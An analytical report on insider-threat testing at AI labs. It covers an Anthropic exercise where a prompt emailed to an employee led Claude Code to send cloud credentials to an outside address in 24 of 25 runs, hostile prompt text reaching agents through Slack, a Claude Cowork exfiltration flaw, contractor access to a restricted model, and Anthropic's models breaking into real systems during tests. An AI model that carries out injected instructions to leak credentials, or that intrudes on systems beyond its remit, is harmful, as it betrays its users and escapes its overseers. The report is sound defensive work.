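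## Credentials stolen through a deceived employee: Anthropic's 2026 exercise

An outsider can obtain an insider's access by deceiving someone who has it. AI assistants add a new way to do this, because they act with their user's permissions and follow written instructions. Anthropic now routinely gives its model Claude enough access to take down an internal service, which the company would have refused to do a year earlier. In February 2026, Anthropic ran an internal red-team exercise in which a tester stole credentials through an employee's assistant. *How we contain Claude across products* is the main account of the exercise.

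### The exercise

The tester, a researcher at Anthropic, emailed an employee a request for help that looked like ordinary collaboration. The email contained a prompt for Claude Code, the company's coding assistant, which can read files and run commands on the user's machine. The prompt looked routine, but when the employee ran it, Claude sent cloud credentials from the machine to an outside address. In 25 repeats of the same prompt, Claude sent the credentials 24 times.

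Cloud credentials are keys that let people and programs use a company's rented computers and storage. A thief can often use a copied key from another machine, without the employee's password or laptop. The employee in the exercise started the assistant willingly but did not knowingly give anyone the key, so the credential was compromised rather than shared.

### Why checks on the user's intent failed

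In the Grok cases, prompt injection meant hostile text in a post or profile that the model happened to read. Anthropic calls its exercise a direct prompt injection because the hostile text came from the user. The company's defences inside the model, which include training and classifiers (programs that judge whether an action looks harmful), depend heavily on what the user wants. If a user asks for a summary of a web page and the page contains an instruction to send out a password, that instruction conflicts with the request, and a classifier can detect the conflict. In the exercise, the attacker's instructions were the user's request, so there was no conflict to detect.

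A good score against prompt injection may therefore be a poor measure of resistance to this kind of attack. On one benchmark, attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7 in about 0.1 per cent of single attempts, and in 5 to 6 per cent of cases when they could adapt over 100 attempts. These figures are not directly comparable with the exercise's 24 out of 25, because the tasks differed and Anthropic does not name the model used in the exercise.

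Anthropic argues that a human contractor given the same script would have done the same. That is plausible for a hurried contractor, but a careful one might have asked why a routine task involved sending credentials to an unfamiliar address. A model could also learn to question such transfers, no matter who requests them. This would probably stop some thefts, but developers sometimes have good reasons to move credentials, and an attacker can keep rewording the request until the model complies.

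Asking the employee to approve each step would not have helped much either. Anthropic considers such reviews weak, and in its data Claude Code users approved about 93 per cent of permission requests. Someone who has already agreed to run a colleague's prompt has even less reason to refuse. InfoQ (2026) presents the exercise as evidence that approvals and classifiers both have limits, although Anthropic does not mention in its account whether the assistant asked for approval before sending the credentials.

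Anthropic has since introduced an automatic mode in which a classifier makes the safer approval decisions. It stops about 83 per cent of "overeager" actions, in which the assistant goes beyond what the user wanted, and wrongly blocks about 0.4 per cent of harmless commands. Those figures do not measure how well it would stop harmful actions that are part of the user's own request.

### Limits on files and outgoing traffic

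Anthropic concluded that only limits on the assistant's environment work reliably in this situation. A file boundary can keep the assistant from reading the credentials, and egress controls can block the transfer regardless of who asked for it or why. Either one would have stopped the theft. However, a file boundary protects only the locations that someone remembered to close off, and egress controls, which cover every file the assistant can read, have to let some traffic through.

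Claude Code has a sandbox, a restricted environment enforced by the operating system, that lets the assistant read files but blocks network access by default. The sandbox also reduced permission requests by 84 per cent, so users may consider each one more carefully.

A flaw in another Anthropic product shows why a list of approved destinations is not enough. Claude Cowork, an assistant for general office work, ran in a virtual machine (a simulated computer separated from the user's own) and could contact only approved addresses. One of these was Anthropic's service, which the product needed to work. Someone outside the company reported that a malicious file could make Claude upload the user's other files to an attacker's account on that service. The filter allowed the upload because it checked only the destination.

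Google had a similar problem when Linwei Ding copied files to a personal account on Google's own cloud service. Anthropic fixed its flaw by checking that each request carries the token, or temporary pass, issued for that session. A lab testing its egress controls should therefore try sending data to an unapproved account on an approved service, as well as to an unapproved address.

"Only" is too strong if the aim is to limit damage as well as prevent theft. A stolen key is less useful to a thief if it expires within an hour or works only from the lab's own network. Anthropic's hourly logins and location checks limit damage in this way. They don't depend on the model's judgement either, and they still apply after a key is stolen.

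Isolation can also make an attack harder to see. Companies considering Claude Cowork asked why their security software could not look inside the virtual machine that contained the assistant. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve logs afterwards but acknowledges that this is not live monitoring. A lab should therefore remeasure its detection time after isolating an assistant, since a theft that used to trigger an alert within minutes might now appear only in a log that someone reads the next day.

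### How the prompt reached other agents

After the exercise, staff posted the working prompt in Slack, the company's internal messaging system, to discuss it. Someone pointed out that some of Anthropic's internal AI agents read Slack. The discussion had exposed the hostile text to other agents, which had their own access. The team added a canary string to the thread so that it would notice if an agent picked up the text. Anthropic does not report whether any agent did.

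A canary string helps only if someone searches the agents' logs and output for it, and by then an agent may already have followed the instructions. It is safer to keep working attack text where no agent can read it. Labs could test for this exposure by posting a harmless marked instruction, such as a request to include an invented word in the next reply, and checking which agents obey it. This test is a proposal of this report, and Anthropic does not report running it.

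Anthropic also warns that hostile text can get into an agent's memory and reload each time the agent starts. Clean-up after a test like this should therefore include the memories of any agents that could have read the prompt, as well as the usual accounts, keys and files.

### What 24 out of 25 supports

Treating the 25 repeats as independent gives a 95 per cent interval of roughly 80 to 99 per cent for the true success rate with that prompt and set-up. Even at the low end, the assistant would send out the credentials four times in five. This assistant was almost certainly not a reliable defence against this prompt with no other barrier in place.

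The interval does not cover other prompts, models or company set-ups. The testers would need many different prompts to find out how often such attacks succeed in general.

The exercise also provides almost no evidence about how many employees would run the prompt, because Anthropic reports one deceived employee but not how many people the tester approached. If the tester approached only that person, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the share of staff who would be deceived runs from about 3 to 100 per cent.

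### The San Diego trial

Field studies of phishing provide better evidence about people. One of the largest trials took place at UC San Diego Health in 2023. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) reports results for 19,789 employees who received simulated phishing emails in eight monthly rounds. An employee failed a round by clicking on the link in the email.

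The organisation randomly assigned staff to five groups of about 3,950 each. Four groups each saw a different kind of training when they clicked. The training was either a page to read or an interactive exercise, and was either general or about the email that had just deceived them. The fifth saw only an error page. The organisation also varied which emails people received and in what order, so the researchers could separate the effect of training from the difficulty of the emails.

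On average, the trained groups clicked on the emails 1.7 percentage points less often than the untrained group. The choice of email mattered far more, as click rates ranged from 1.8 per cent for a message about resetting an Outlook password to 30.8 per cent for one about a change to holiday policy.

Staff also had to complete general security training every year, but those who had done it recently failed about as often as those who had done it long ago. By the end of the eight months, 56 per cent of employees had clicked at least once, up from 9.7 per cent after the first round. Employees who had avoided seven emails sometimes clicked on the eighth, so a lab cannot deal with the problem by finding and watching a few gullible people.

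More than half of the training sessions that followed a click ended within ten seconds, and staff completed only 24 per cent of all sessions. Those who had completed an interactive session were 19 per cent less likely to fail later, though Ho and colleagues could not rule out that people who finish such sessions are more careful to begin with. People who completed several read-only pages did worse afterwards, possibly because they saw several pages only if they clicked often.

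The trial covered one organisation and counted a click as a failure, although a click does not always lead to a theft. Even the error page may have taught some people to be suspicious.

### Other studies and the industry's reply

An earlier trial, reported in *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021), followed more than 14,000 employees of one company for 15 months. Training shown after a click did not make them more resistant to phishing and may have made some more susceptible.

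In *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, Rozema and Davis (2025) tried to reproduce such results with 12,511 staff of a US financial technology company. Each person received one simulated phishing email. Beforehand, about half had watched videos and taken a quiz, nearly all the rest had also done interactive exercises, and only 462 had received no training. Among trained staff, 10.5 per cent clicked, compared with 9.8 per cent of untrained staff, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

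The untrained group was too small to rule out a modest benefit from training. The 95 per cent interval for the difference in click rates runs from about two percentage points lower with training to about three and a half points higher, so it includes the 1.7-point benefit found in San Diego. Some of Rozema and Davis's estimates also suggest that training helped against the hardest emails, but probably fewer than 200 untrained people received a hard email for that comparison.

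If only people who click on a simulated phishing email receive training, comparing trained and untrained people mostly means comparing those who click easily with those who do not. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) addressed this problem by analysing 17 rounds of simulated phishing sent to 19,341 university employees between 2016 and 2020. People who had clicked on one email clicked on the next 20 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for those who had not.

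Hydari and colleagues attributed most of this gap to lasting differences between people. They estimated that clicking and then seeing the training page raised the chance of another click by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. Some page designs largely removed this effect, including those that explicitly encouraged staff to report suspicious emails. The study supports the doubts about common forms of training but suggests that better-designed pages could do less harm or some good.

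Companies that sell training report much larger benefits. KnowBe4 (2026), which supplied the annual training at UC San Diego Health, claims that susceptibility falls by 79 per cent, to 4.2 per cent, after a year of consistent training. It draws on 42 million simulated emails sent to 14.8 million people. However large the sample, a fall over time does not show that training caused it, because the later emails may be less convincing. In the San Diego trial, an organisation that sent the holiday email first and a fake login warning a year later would have recorded a 94 per cent fall even if nobody had learned anything.

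*Phish Out of Water* (Jacobs, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) gives a recent figure from a test on more than 50,000 Walmart employees. The researchers studied which cues help people recognise a false email and did not test training.

| Study | Clicked | Reported the email |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, healthcare | 1.8% to 30.8%, depending on the email | Not studied |
| Rozema and Davis, financial technology | 10.4% | 9.6% |
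| Hydari and colleagues, university | 12.5% | 5.6% |
| Jacobs and colleagues, retail | 7.2% | 16.8% |

### From clicks to stolen credentials

Running a prompt takes more effort than clicking a link, so fewer people may do it. In the university data, 12.5 per cent of recipients clicked, but only 3 per cent submitted credentials in the rounds that asked for them. But staff at an AI lab exchange code and prompts every day, so a request to run a prompt may seem more normal to them than a request for a password. None of the field studies measured this.

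Even the lower figure would be a problem for a lab. Suppose an attacker sends a prompt to 20 employees, each has a 3 per cent chance of running it, and the assistant then sends out the credentials 96 per cent of the time. The attacker has a 44 per cent chance of getting at least one set of credentials (1 − (1 − 0.03 × 0.96)²⁰). If each employee has a 10 per cent chance of running the prompt, the attacker's chance rises to 87 per cent.

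A lab could replace these guesses by sending a harmless marked prompt to a random sample of its own staff. With 300 people and a true rate of 10 per cent, the result would usually be within about 3.4 percentage points of that rate. The lab should use several different emails, because the result from a single email might reflect only how convincing that email was. Staff at UC San Diego Health knew that the organisation ran simulations, and it assured them that their results would not affect their employment. The financial technology company excluded distressing subjects such as family emergencies. A lab should adopt both protections.

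Ho and colleagues suggest that technical measures may be a better use of an organisation's money than training. They mention physical security keys and password managers that fill in a password only on the correct website. Both help when a false website asks for a password, but neither would have stopped the theft at Anthropic, because the employee did not type in a password and the assistant sent out credentials already on the machine. A lab needs the limits on files and outgoing traffic to defend against that attack, and it can also avoid keeping long-lived keys on laptops.

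Employees can still help by reporting suspicious messages. Rozema and Davis found that half of all reports arrived within 21 minutes. Of the 17 emails that drew both clicks and reports, nine were reported before anyone clicked, typically about half an hour before. That gives a security team time to remove the email from other inboxes. But an assistant may send out a key within seconds of starting, so for the first person deceived, a report mainly helps the lab cancel the key sooner.

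### A compromised-credential test

A compromised-credential test examines what a thief could do with an employee's stolen credentials, without testing the deception used to get them. The control group creates an account with an ordinary researcher's permissions and gives its credentials to the red team, which uses them as an outsider would. Starting from a supplied account is established practice in assumed-breach tests. The design below is for AI labs and draws partly on Anthropic's exercise, but no lab has documented using it in this form.

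The red team should receive one credential at a time. A thief who has copied a cloud key does not necessarily have the employee's password, laptop or security key, so a test that hands over the whole account would overstate the damage from a theft like the one at Anthropic. The lab can test the cloud key first, then an open login session, then the password without the second factor.

The red team lists what each credential can reach. It opens only canary files the control group placed in several projects, and it does not copy real material. The control group then compares the list with what a researcher in that role needs. Any excess access counts as a finding even if the defenders respond quickly, because a real thief might be faster.

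The list may include more credentials, as it did in both of CISA's 2024 tests. At a lab, the red team should report any real person's credentials immediately and continue only with substitutes from the control group, so that the test does not put a colleague's account at risk.

Time to detect is measured from the red team's first use of the credential. Because the credential is valid, defenders can recognise the theft only from the context in which it is used. A newly created account has no history to compare with, which could make detection either easier or harder than in a real theft. Someone should therefore use the account for ordinary work for several weeks before the test. The red team can then try the credential once from an outside network and once from inside the lab. If defenders notice only the outside attempt, they probably rely on location and would miss a thief who had taken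 over a machine in the building.

The control group can also place a canary key, which opens nothing, beside the real ones. A thief who copies every key on the machine and tries them all would trigger it.

The exercise needs to time the revocation of each credential separately, because resetting a password does not always close open sessions or cancel cloud keys. The red team keeps trying each credential until it stops working. If the password stops working after ten minutes, the sessions after 40 minutes and the cloud key after six hours, the time to contain is six hours. The red team should also use its access to create one new marked key, as a real thief might do to keep access. The defenders pass only if they find that key too.

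AI assistants make revocation more complicated. Claude Cowork keeps the user's credentials outside its virtual machine and gives each session a limited token, which Anthropic can revoke without cancelling the user's own access. A lab with a similar design should test that defenders can stop every agent working for an employee by suspending the employee's account, and that they can revoke one agent's token without interrupting the employee's work.

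Anthropic has not settled whether agents in general should have their own identities or inherit their user's. If an assistant works under the employee's name, the logs of a theft may look the same whether the employee was deceived or dishonest. The control group should therefore give investigators the logs from a simulated theft and ask them which actions the employee took and which the assistant took. Outside reviewers have tested how well labs monitor their own AI agents and found gaps, some of which the labs have since fixed.

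## Shared credentials at vendors: access to Claude Mythos Preview

Unlike the employee in Anthropic's exercise, who did not knowingly give anyone a key, some people lend their access on purpose. A lab is less likely to notice this when the lender works for an outside company. AI labs rely on vendors whose contractors write training examples, rate models' answers and test new models. These contractors are insiders because they have authorised access, but the vendor hires and supervises them.

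In April 2026, people gained unauthorised access to Claude Mythos Preview through a vendor. Anthropic had described the model as better than all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software flaws, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026). The company had offered it only to about 50 organisations, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, to test and secure their own systems. The two accounts of unauthorised access differ on who was involved and how they got in.

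### Two accounts of the access

Bloomberg reported on 21 April that a small group from a private online forum had been using Claude Mythos Preview since the day Anthropic announced it. One forum member worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models, and the group used that person's credentials. They also used details from a data breach at Mercor, an AI recruiting and training startup, to find the model.

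Bloomberg relied on one person familiar with the matter, along with documents, screenshots and a live demonstration. The demonstration is good evidence that the group had access, but it does little to confirm how they got it. It is also unclear whether the forum member lent the credentials or the others used them without consent, in which case they would be compromised rather than shared.

Ram Varadarajan, who runs the security company Acalvio, told SiliconANGLE that the access required only "a contractor, a URL pattern and a Day-One guess". If he is right, the group worked out the model's web address from the pattern of other addresses. Hiding an address is weak protection, and the system should still have refused the contractor's credentials unless that person's work included the model. *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos*, published by Tom's Hardware,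 attributes the access to a chain of breaches in third-party tools. After a breach at a vendor, a lab should assume that outsiders know every model name and address the vendor held.

The other account comes from Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company investigated an outside tip in April and found that some contractors at data-labelling vendors had used a software flaw to get an API key, which lets a program use a model directly. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* places the flaw in a data collection platform. The contractors used models outside their assigned work. This access remained available for several weeks, and for about two of them it included Mythos Preview without the classifiers that normally block help with biological weapons.

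Anthropic contained the incident within 90 minutes of learning about it and closed the access route the same day. Nobody took model weights, reached customer data or got into the company's core networks. Anthropic reviewed the logs and considers the risk low, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Risk Report*. He agrees that the contractors are unlikely to have used the model for biological weapons, but worries more that someone collected its answers to train another model.

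### One event or two

| | Bloomberg's report, April | Anthropic's risk report, August |
|---|---|---|
| Who | A group from an online forum, including one contractor | A few contractors at data-labelling vendors |
| Means of access | The contractor's credentials and details from the Mercor breach | An API key obtained through a flaw |
| Duration | From launch day, with regular use since | Several weeks, about two of them with Mythos Preview |
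| How it came to light | A person familiar with the matter spoke to Bloomberg | An outside tip |
| Other models | Other unreleased models, according to Bloomberg's source | Models outside the contractors' assigned work |

Both accounts describe access to the same model, in the same month, through a vendor. In April, Anthropic's spokesperson said the company was investigating access through a vendor's environment and had no sign that the access went further, which also fits the August account. If there was only one event, a contractor might have obtained the key and shared it with the forum, and Bloomberg's enquiries might even have been the outside tip.

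But the accounts differ on who was involved and whether they used a lent login or exploited a flaw to obtain a key. Neither The Next Web nor *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* mentions a forum or Mercor in describing the contractors' access. The published accounts do not make clear whether they describe one event or two.

The difference affects which defences a lab should test. If Bloomberg's version is correct, the lab should test its checks on who is using a valid account. If Anthropic's version is correct, insiders obtained a key they were never meant to have, so the lab should also test how its platforms store and issue keys. A lab can test both before the question is settled.

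### Containment after a tip

Anthropic's 90-minute response time starts from when someone told the company about the access, but Mythos Preview was exposed for about two weeks. The Next Web mentions no earlier alert from Anthropic's own monitoring. If there was none, a test record should list the access as undetected, just as the federal agency's defenders were not credited with detecting an intrusion that CISA had to reveal to them.

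Defenders who receive a tip learn that something is wrong and roughly where to look. They still have to confirm the tip, find the key and cancel it, which Anthropic evidently did quickly. To detect the access without a tip, Anthropic would have had to pick out the contractors' requests from a large amount of legitimate traffic.

An average response time, like an average detection time, is misleading if it leaves out the incidents that nobody noticed. If contractors misuse ten keys in a year and outsiders report only two, a lab can truthfully claim a 90-minute average even though the other eight keys still work.

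The measurement also depends on whether "learning of it" means the moment the tip arrived or the moment an employee read or confirmed it. In a test, the control group should send a tip about a marked key to the public reporting address and start timing when the message arrives.

Anthropic also needed outside news to discover that its models had broken into real systems during tests. A letter to Anthropic from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, says that by the company's own account the earliest incident went unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic began reviewing its transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. The letter argues that nothing in Anthropic's response suggests its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. The dates are consistent with that claim, but it is a critic's inference.

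A restricted model should be easier to monitor than ordinary office activity because only a short list of people and organisations should be using it. The lab can compare each day's users with that list and investigate every difference, with few false alarms. The list has to identify individual people or keys, because if it only includes approved vendors, a contractor who borrows a colleague's access will look legitimate.

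### Eleven months without classifiers or their logs

A larger and longer problem on the same vendor platforms was that Anthropic's blocking classifiers for biological weapons did not run on any human feedback traffic from May 2025 until April 2026. Contractors use these platforms to talk to models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had access, most of whom could hold open-ended conversations, and they generated around 133 million exchanges.

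The cause was a software setting intended only for internal use. It turned off both the blocking and the logging of anything the classifiers would have flagged, so reviewers received nothing to investigate. The log would have been empty whatever the contractors typed, so it could not show whether they had tried anything harmful.

Outside vendors had vetted the contractors. The Next Web quotes Anthropic as admitting that many vendors' screening could not have stopped even the less capable attackers it worries about. Before April 2026, such an attacker could probably have got a job at a vendor, for example as a red-teamer who tries to make models misbehave.

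Anthropic had kept the raw transcripts, so it could have another model, Claude Sonnet 5, check everything the contractors had written. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 red-teaming transcripts chosen at random. They found no clearly concerning misuse, although a handful of conversations could have had both harmless and harmful uses.

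The review is weakest on red-teaming. Anthropic identified a red-teaming job as a likely way in for an attacker, because harmful questions are part of the work, but staff read only 30 of the 378 red-teaming transcripts. If none of those 30 was concerning, as many as 34 of the 378 could still be, at 95 per cent confidence.

Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised the real-world risk, partly because most conversations were short and serious help with a weapon would take repeated interaction over weeks. Mowshowitz objects that a single answer could be enough for someone stuck on one problem. The totals also weaken Anthropic's argument a little, since 133 million exchanges among 50,000 people averages about 2,700 each. Someone could have spread a project over many short conversations, and a review that judges each transcript separately might miss the pattern.

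The commentary *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026) recommends keeping logs independent of the switch that controls blocking, and regularly sending material that the filter is supposed to catch. Both suggestions would have helped here. A lab could program its classifiers to recognise a meaningless marked phrase, then send that phrase every day from an ordinary contractor's account. It would check separately whether the system blocked the message and whether a log recorded it. Daily checks would have revealed the gap within a day or so of its opening.

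The tester has to send the phrase from the vendor's platform, because the same check on Anthropic's own customer service could have passed every day for eleven months. The phrase also tests only whether the classifiers are running and connected to the logs. Measuring how well they recognise dangerous requests requires separate tests.

### Why the February report missed the vendors

Anthropic published its first risk report in February 2026, when the gap was about nine months old. The company now says the report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". After finding the gap, Anthropic revised its February rating for known kinds of chemical and biological weapons from "very low" to "low". It also now considers similar undiscovered problems more likely.

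The same mistake can limit an insider test. If the control group takes its scope from the latest risk assessment, the test will repeat the assessment's omissions, and a good result will seem to confirm both. The control group should start with the model and list every account, key and platform that has sent it a request in the past month. Any source missing from the official scope is a finding, even before the red team starts. Traffic on the scale of 133 million exchanges is hard to overlook in such a list, because the lab needs computing power to answer it.

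The lab should also list everything that has an exemption. Only traffic from the lab's own staff should carry an internal-use flag, so the control group can check flagged accounts against the staff directory. Such a flag may start as a convenience for a few engineers and later spread to people they don't know.

A lab needs vendors' permission to test them. The contract can allow the lab to run agreed exercises, require the vendor to keep login records for a set period, and require each side to report suspected misuse within a fixed number of hours. It should also cover the vendor's subcontractors, since many contractors may work for one.

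### A test with a lent account

The test below is a new design based on the two reports of the Mythos Preview access, not a documented exercise at Anthropic or its vendors. A consenting contractor lends a marked account to a tester, who uses it from a different device and location.

The test differs from a stolen-credential test because the account's owner cooperates and keeps working. A contractor who wants to help can approve the login prompts, so a second factor or an hourly login protects much less than it does against a thief. The defenders have to notice that two people are using an account meant for one.

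| What the tester does | Control being tested | What counts as a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Logs in on an unregistered laptop | Device binding, which ties an account to approved machines | The login fails and a person learns of the attempt |
| Works while the contractor is logged in | Detection of simultaneous sessions | The system ends a session, or an analyst contacts the contractor that day |
| Logs in from another city | Comparison of login locations | An analyst asks how one person could be in both places |
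| Uses an API key that the contractor created | Network limits and key expiry | The key fails outside approved networks and stops working on its expiry date |
| Requests a model outside the contractor's assignment | Separate permission for each model | The request fails and the lab receives an alert |

The last request goes to a decoy, which has the name and access rules of a restricted model but returns only a fixed sentence. The account cannot reach any real unreleased model or customer data. The control group includes someone from the vendor. The contractor is paid for their time and promised in writing that taking part will not affect their job. Lending an account normally breaks the vendor's rules, so the authorisation must permit this particular loan.

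After each pass, the control group lifts that control for the marked account, for example by registering the second laptop as an approved device, so the tester can continue. It keeps a list of these exceptions so it can remove them all afterwards.

Device binding is probably the most useful of these controls at a large vendor, because it blocks sharing without relying on an analyst's judgment. It doesn't help if the contractor also lends out the laptop. Location checks are less reliable, since company networks and privacy services can make a login appear to come from another country. The lab should run the location rule on a month of past logins and count the false alarms before relying on it.

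To test expiry, the tester tries the key again just after its expiry date. The control group also ends the contractor's fictional assignment early and checks whether the key stops working then or only on the original date. If the key still works after the assignment ends, the contractor has access they no longer need.

The control group should record separately when the vendor notices, when the lab notices and when the access stops. If the vendor sees the second device after two hours but tells the lab three days later, the lab finds out after 74 hours even though the vendor's monitoring worked. If the lab notices first, the vendor may not be reading its own alerts. If neither side notices, the investigators should find out whether each was relying on the other.

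A pass at one vendor is weak evidence about the rest, because each may have its own devices, login system and security staff. If a lab with 20 vendors tests five at random and all pass, it can be 95 per cent confident only that no more than eight of the 20 would fail. The lab can run the automatic parts of the test, such as logging in from an unregistered device, at all 20 and reserve the longer exercise for vendors whose contractors can reach unreleased models.

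### Why people lend accounts

Most people who lend an account probably mean no harm. A new contractor may have work due before their login arrives. A vendor may have bought fewer accounts than it has workers, or one shift may leave a session open for the next so that nobody loses their place. People also cover for sick colleagues or help someone whose laptop has broken. The former intern who scanned Linwei Ding's badge said Ding had asked for the scans, and it is hard to refuse a more senior colleague a favour.

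Curiosity is another reason. Tim Mackey of the security company Black Duck told SiliconANGLE that Anthropic's marketing of Mythos Preview worked as a challenge, much like a hacking contest. Bloomberg's source said the group had not used the model for cybersecurity, and the group reportedly avoided offensive tasks to escape detection. That restraint does not show the group was harmless, because Anthropic had no control over who else might receive the same access.

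Many organisations threaten to dismiss anyone who shares a credential. Some penalty is reasonable for anyone who knowingly gives outsiders access to a restricted model. But if every case leads to dismissal, a contractor who lends a login and then notices strange activity has a strong reason not to report it. Colleagues who know about the loan may also stay silent to protect a friend. Anthropic learned about the April access from a tip, so a lab that discourages reports may lose its best source of information.

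Vendors may avoid looking for account sharing because they fear losing their contracts if they report it. A contract that penalises late reporting more heavily than the sharing itself would give them a reason to look.

A lab can also remove some of the reasons for sharing credentials by issuing temporary accounts within an hour, giving each shift its own logins and letting teams pass unfinished work between accounts. It should measure how long new contractors wait for access, because sharing is likely where waits are long.

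The test can end with the contractor telling the vendor's helpline that they lent their account to someone and are now worried about it. The helpline staff do not know that this is an exercise. They pass if they cancel the old sessions and keys within the hour, tell the lab the same day and give the contractor a working replacement. If they begin by threatening dismissal, the control group should record that as a finding too.

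## Recording the findings and closing the gaps

A single exercise can produce a dozen findings, each recording a weakness the test revealed, the evidence for it, an owner and a deadline. Someone then has to repair each weakness, check that the repair works and find out whether a real insider has already exploited it. Large European banks follow detailed rules for much of this work, and an AI lab could copy most of them.

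### How European banks finish a test

In February 2025 the European Union adopted technical standards for threat-led penetration testing under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA). In these tests, a red team attacks a financial company's live systems as its likely attackers would. The standards apply mainly to the largest banks, payment companies, exchanges and insurers. The European Central Bank gives more practical advice in its *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025), which describes each stage of a test.

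The attack lasts at least 12 weeks, and the defenders do not know about it. When it ends, the leader of the control group tells them, and the closing stages begin.

| Stage | Who does it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Red-team report | The testers | 4 weeks after the attack ends |
| Blue-team report | The defenders | 10 weeks after the attack ends |
| Joint replay and further joint exercises | Both teams | 10 weeks after the attack ends |
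| Summary report and repair plan | The control group, with top management accountable | 8 weeks after the authority confirms that both teams' reports are complete |
| Attestation | The public authority overseeing the test | After it approves the summary and the plan |

The red team's report lists the objectives the testers reached and missed, the methods that worked and failed, and any help the control group gave them. The defenders then go through the attack step by step and list what they detected, with log entries as evidence. CISA had to rely on a critical infrastructure organisation's own account of how it reacted to a test, and requiring log entries would have made those results more certain.

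The ECB's *TIBER-EU Red Team Test Report Guidance* (2025) explains that the two reports supply the timeline for the replay. During the replay, the teams also discuss what the testers could have achieved with more time. They then hold another joint exercise, which can range from a discussion to a technical walk-through, on weaknesses that the test revealed or could not cover.

The ECB prefers testers to leave their tools and access in place until these exercises are over, so that both teams can examine them. That could keep a working route into the bank open for ten weeks. A lab could instead disable the access on the last day of the test and restore it only during the joint sessions. The control group can start fixing a critical flaw while the attack is still running.

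Under the template in the ECB's *TIBER-EU Attestation Guidance* (2025), the authority attests only that the test followed the rules, not that the bank is secure. The attestation gives the dates, the length of the attack, what the test covered and whether the bank used its own staff as testers. Because the authority issues it after approving the repair plan, a bank can hold a valid attestation before it has fixed any of the weaknesses. The ECB describes these tests as snapshots and says only that supervisors might follow up on the repairs.

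### Which stages an AI lab could adopt

A lab can adopt the two reports, the replay and the repair plan without outside help. It should save the relevant logs on the day the test ends. If it normally deletes logs after 60 days, all the logs from the test will be gone before the defenders' report is due at ten weeks.

The full sequence takes at least 18 weeks if the teams use all the time allowed, which is too slow for a small test. After a single canary transfer, each team could write one page within a week and replay the transfer the same afternoon. The order is still worth keeping, because defenders who write their own account have to check what their logs contain.

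DORA allows a bank to use its own staff as testers. The team must have a leader and at least two other members, all employed by the bank for the past 12 months, and the bank must have a policy on conflicts of interest. The ECB treats the use of internal testers as an exception. In insider tests, a lab's own staff have an advantage over outsiders because they know their colleagues' habits, as a real insider would. However, they may be reluctant to embarrass managers who control their careers, and they learn exactly where the defences are weak. A mixed team led by an outsider would reduce that reluctance, but the staff on it would still learn the weaknesses.

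The attestation is the hardest stage to copy. A bank gets it from a public authority that has followed the test from the beginning, so a lab would need an outside body with similar access and an agreed list of things to check. The experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked developing such audit protocols for AI companies and their systems seventh in importance among possible projects. Until a protocol exists, an outside reviewer could confirm some simple facts, such as when the tests took place and whether the record includes every attempt. A complete record matters because a lab could otherwise run ten tests and report only the four that went well.

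### What a finding should contain

For each finding, the European Union requires banks to record the shortcoming, its root cause, the proposed repair with its priority and expected completion, and who is responsible. They must also describe the risk of not fixing the weakness and any risk the repair creates. The record of a finding from an insider test should also include the access the tester started with, because that determines how many real people could do the same. It should show separately whether the defences blocked the act, logged it and raised an alert, and whether anyone responded.

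The record below is invented. It describes a slow transfer of the smaller decoy file from the model-weights test.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Scenario | A researcher slowly copies a compressed model out of the training cluster. The file is a 62.5-gigabyte decoy containing random numbers. |
| Access assumed | An ordinary researcher's account with approved, temporary access to the decoy. No outside help. |
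| Timeline | The transfer began on day 1 at 09:00, at 0.1 megabytes a second, and finished on day 8 at 14:37. The control group told the defenders on day 9. |
| Evidence | The red team's record of its actions, the network gateway's log, and matching hashes of the file sent and the file received. |
| Blocked | No. The transfer was slower than the egress limit of 1 megabyte a second. |
| Logged | Yes. The gateway recorded about 8.6 gigabytes a day. |
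| Alerted | No. The alert rule applies only when an account sends more than 20 gigabytes in a day. |
| Acted on | No. Nobody detected the transfer during the test. |
| Cause | Immediate: the rule treats each day separately. Underlying: staff set the threshold with a full-size model in mind, and nobody had the job of reviewing it as compression improved. |
| Severity | High. A complete copy left the cluster unnoticed. |
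| Owner | Head of detection engineering |
| Deadline | New rule within 14 days. Regular review of thresholds in place within 60 days. |
| Interim measure | An analyst checks the cluster's running totals every morning. |
| Retest result | Same transfer: alert after 56 hours, stopped after 21 gigabytes. Variant using four accounts: no alert. The finding stays open. |

The four separate answers narrow down what the lab has to fix. The gateway recorded the transfer, so the lab needs a better rule and someone to respond to its alerts. A new rule would not have helped if the log had been empty. The matching hashes prove that the whole file arrived, which a traffic total alone could not show.

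The record gives two causes because a lab can fix the first and leave the second in place. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Remediation Plan Guidance* (2025) gives the example of a computer with missing security updates. The bank has to update that computer, but it may also have to improve how it updates all its others. In the invented record, a new threshold would solve the immediate problem, but without regular reviews it would slowly go out of date, as the old one did.

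The owner of a finding needs the authority and budget to make the repair. The head of detection engineering can change an alert rule but probably cannot order researchers to store their files elsewhere, so a finding that requires both changes should have two owners or a more senior one.

### Deciding what to repair first

The ECB advises banks to make one person at management level responsible for the whole repair plan, rank the findings by how critical they are and set closing dates to match, but it gives no formula for the ranking. Multiplying the chance of a theft by its cost is unreliable because nobody knows the chance. If a lab puts it between 0.1 and 2 per cent a year, the result can vary twentyfold. It is more practical to rank findings first by the harm they could allow, then by how many people have the necessary access, then by whether anyone would notice.

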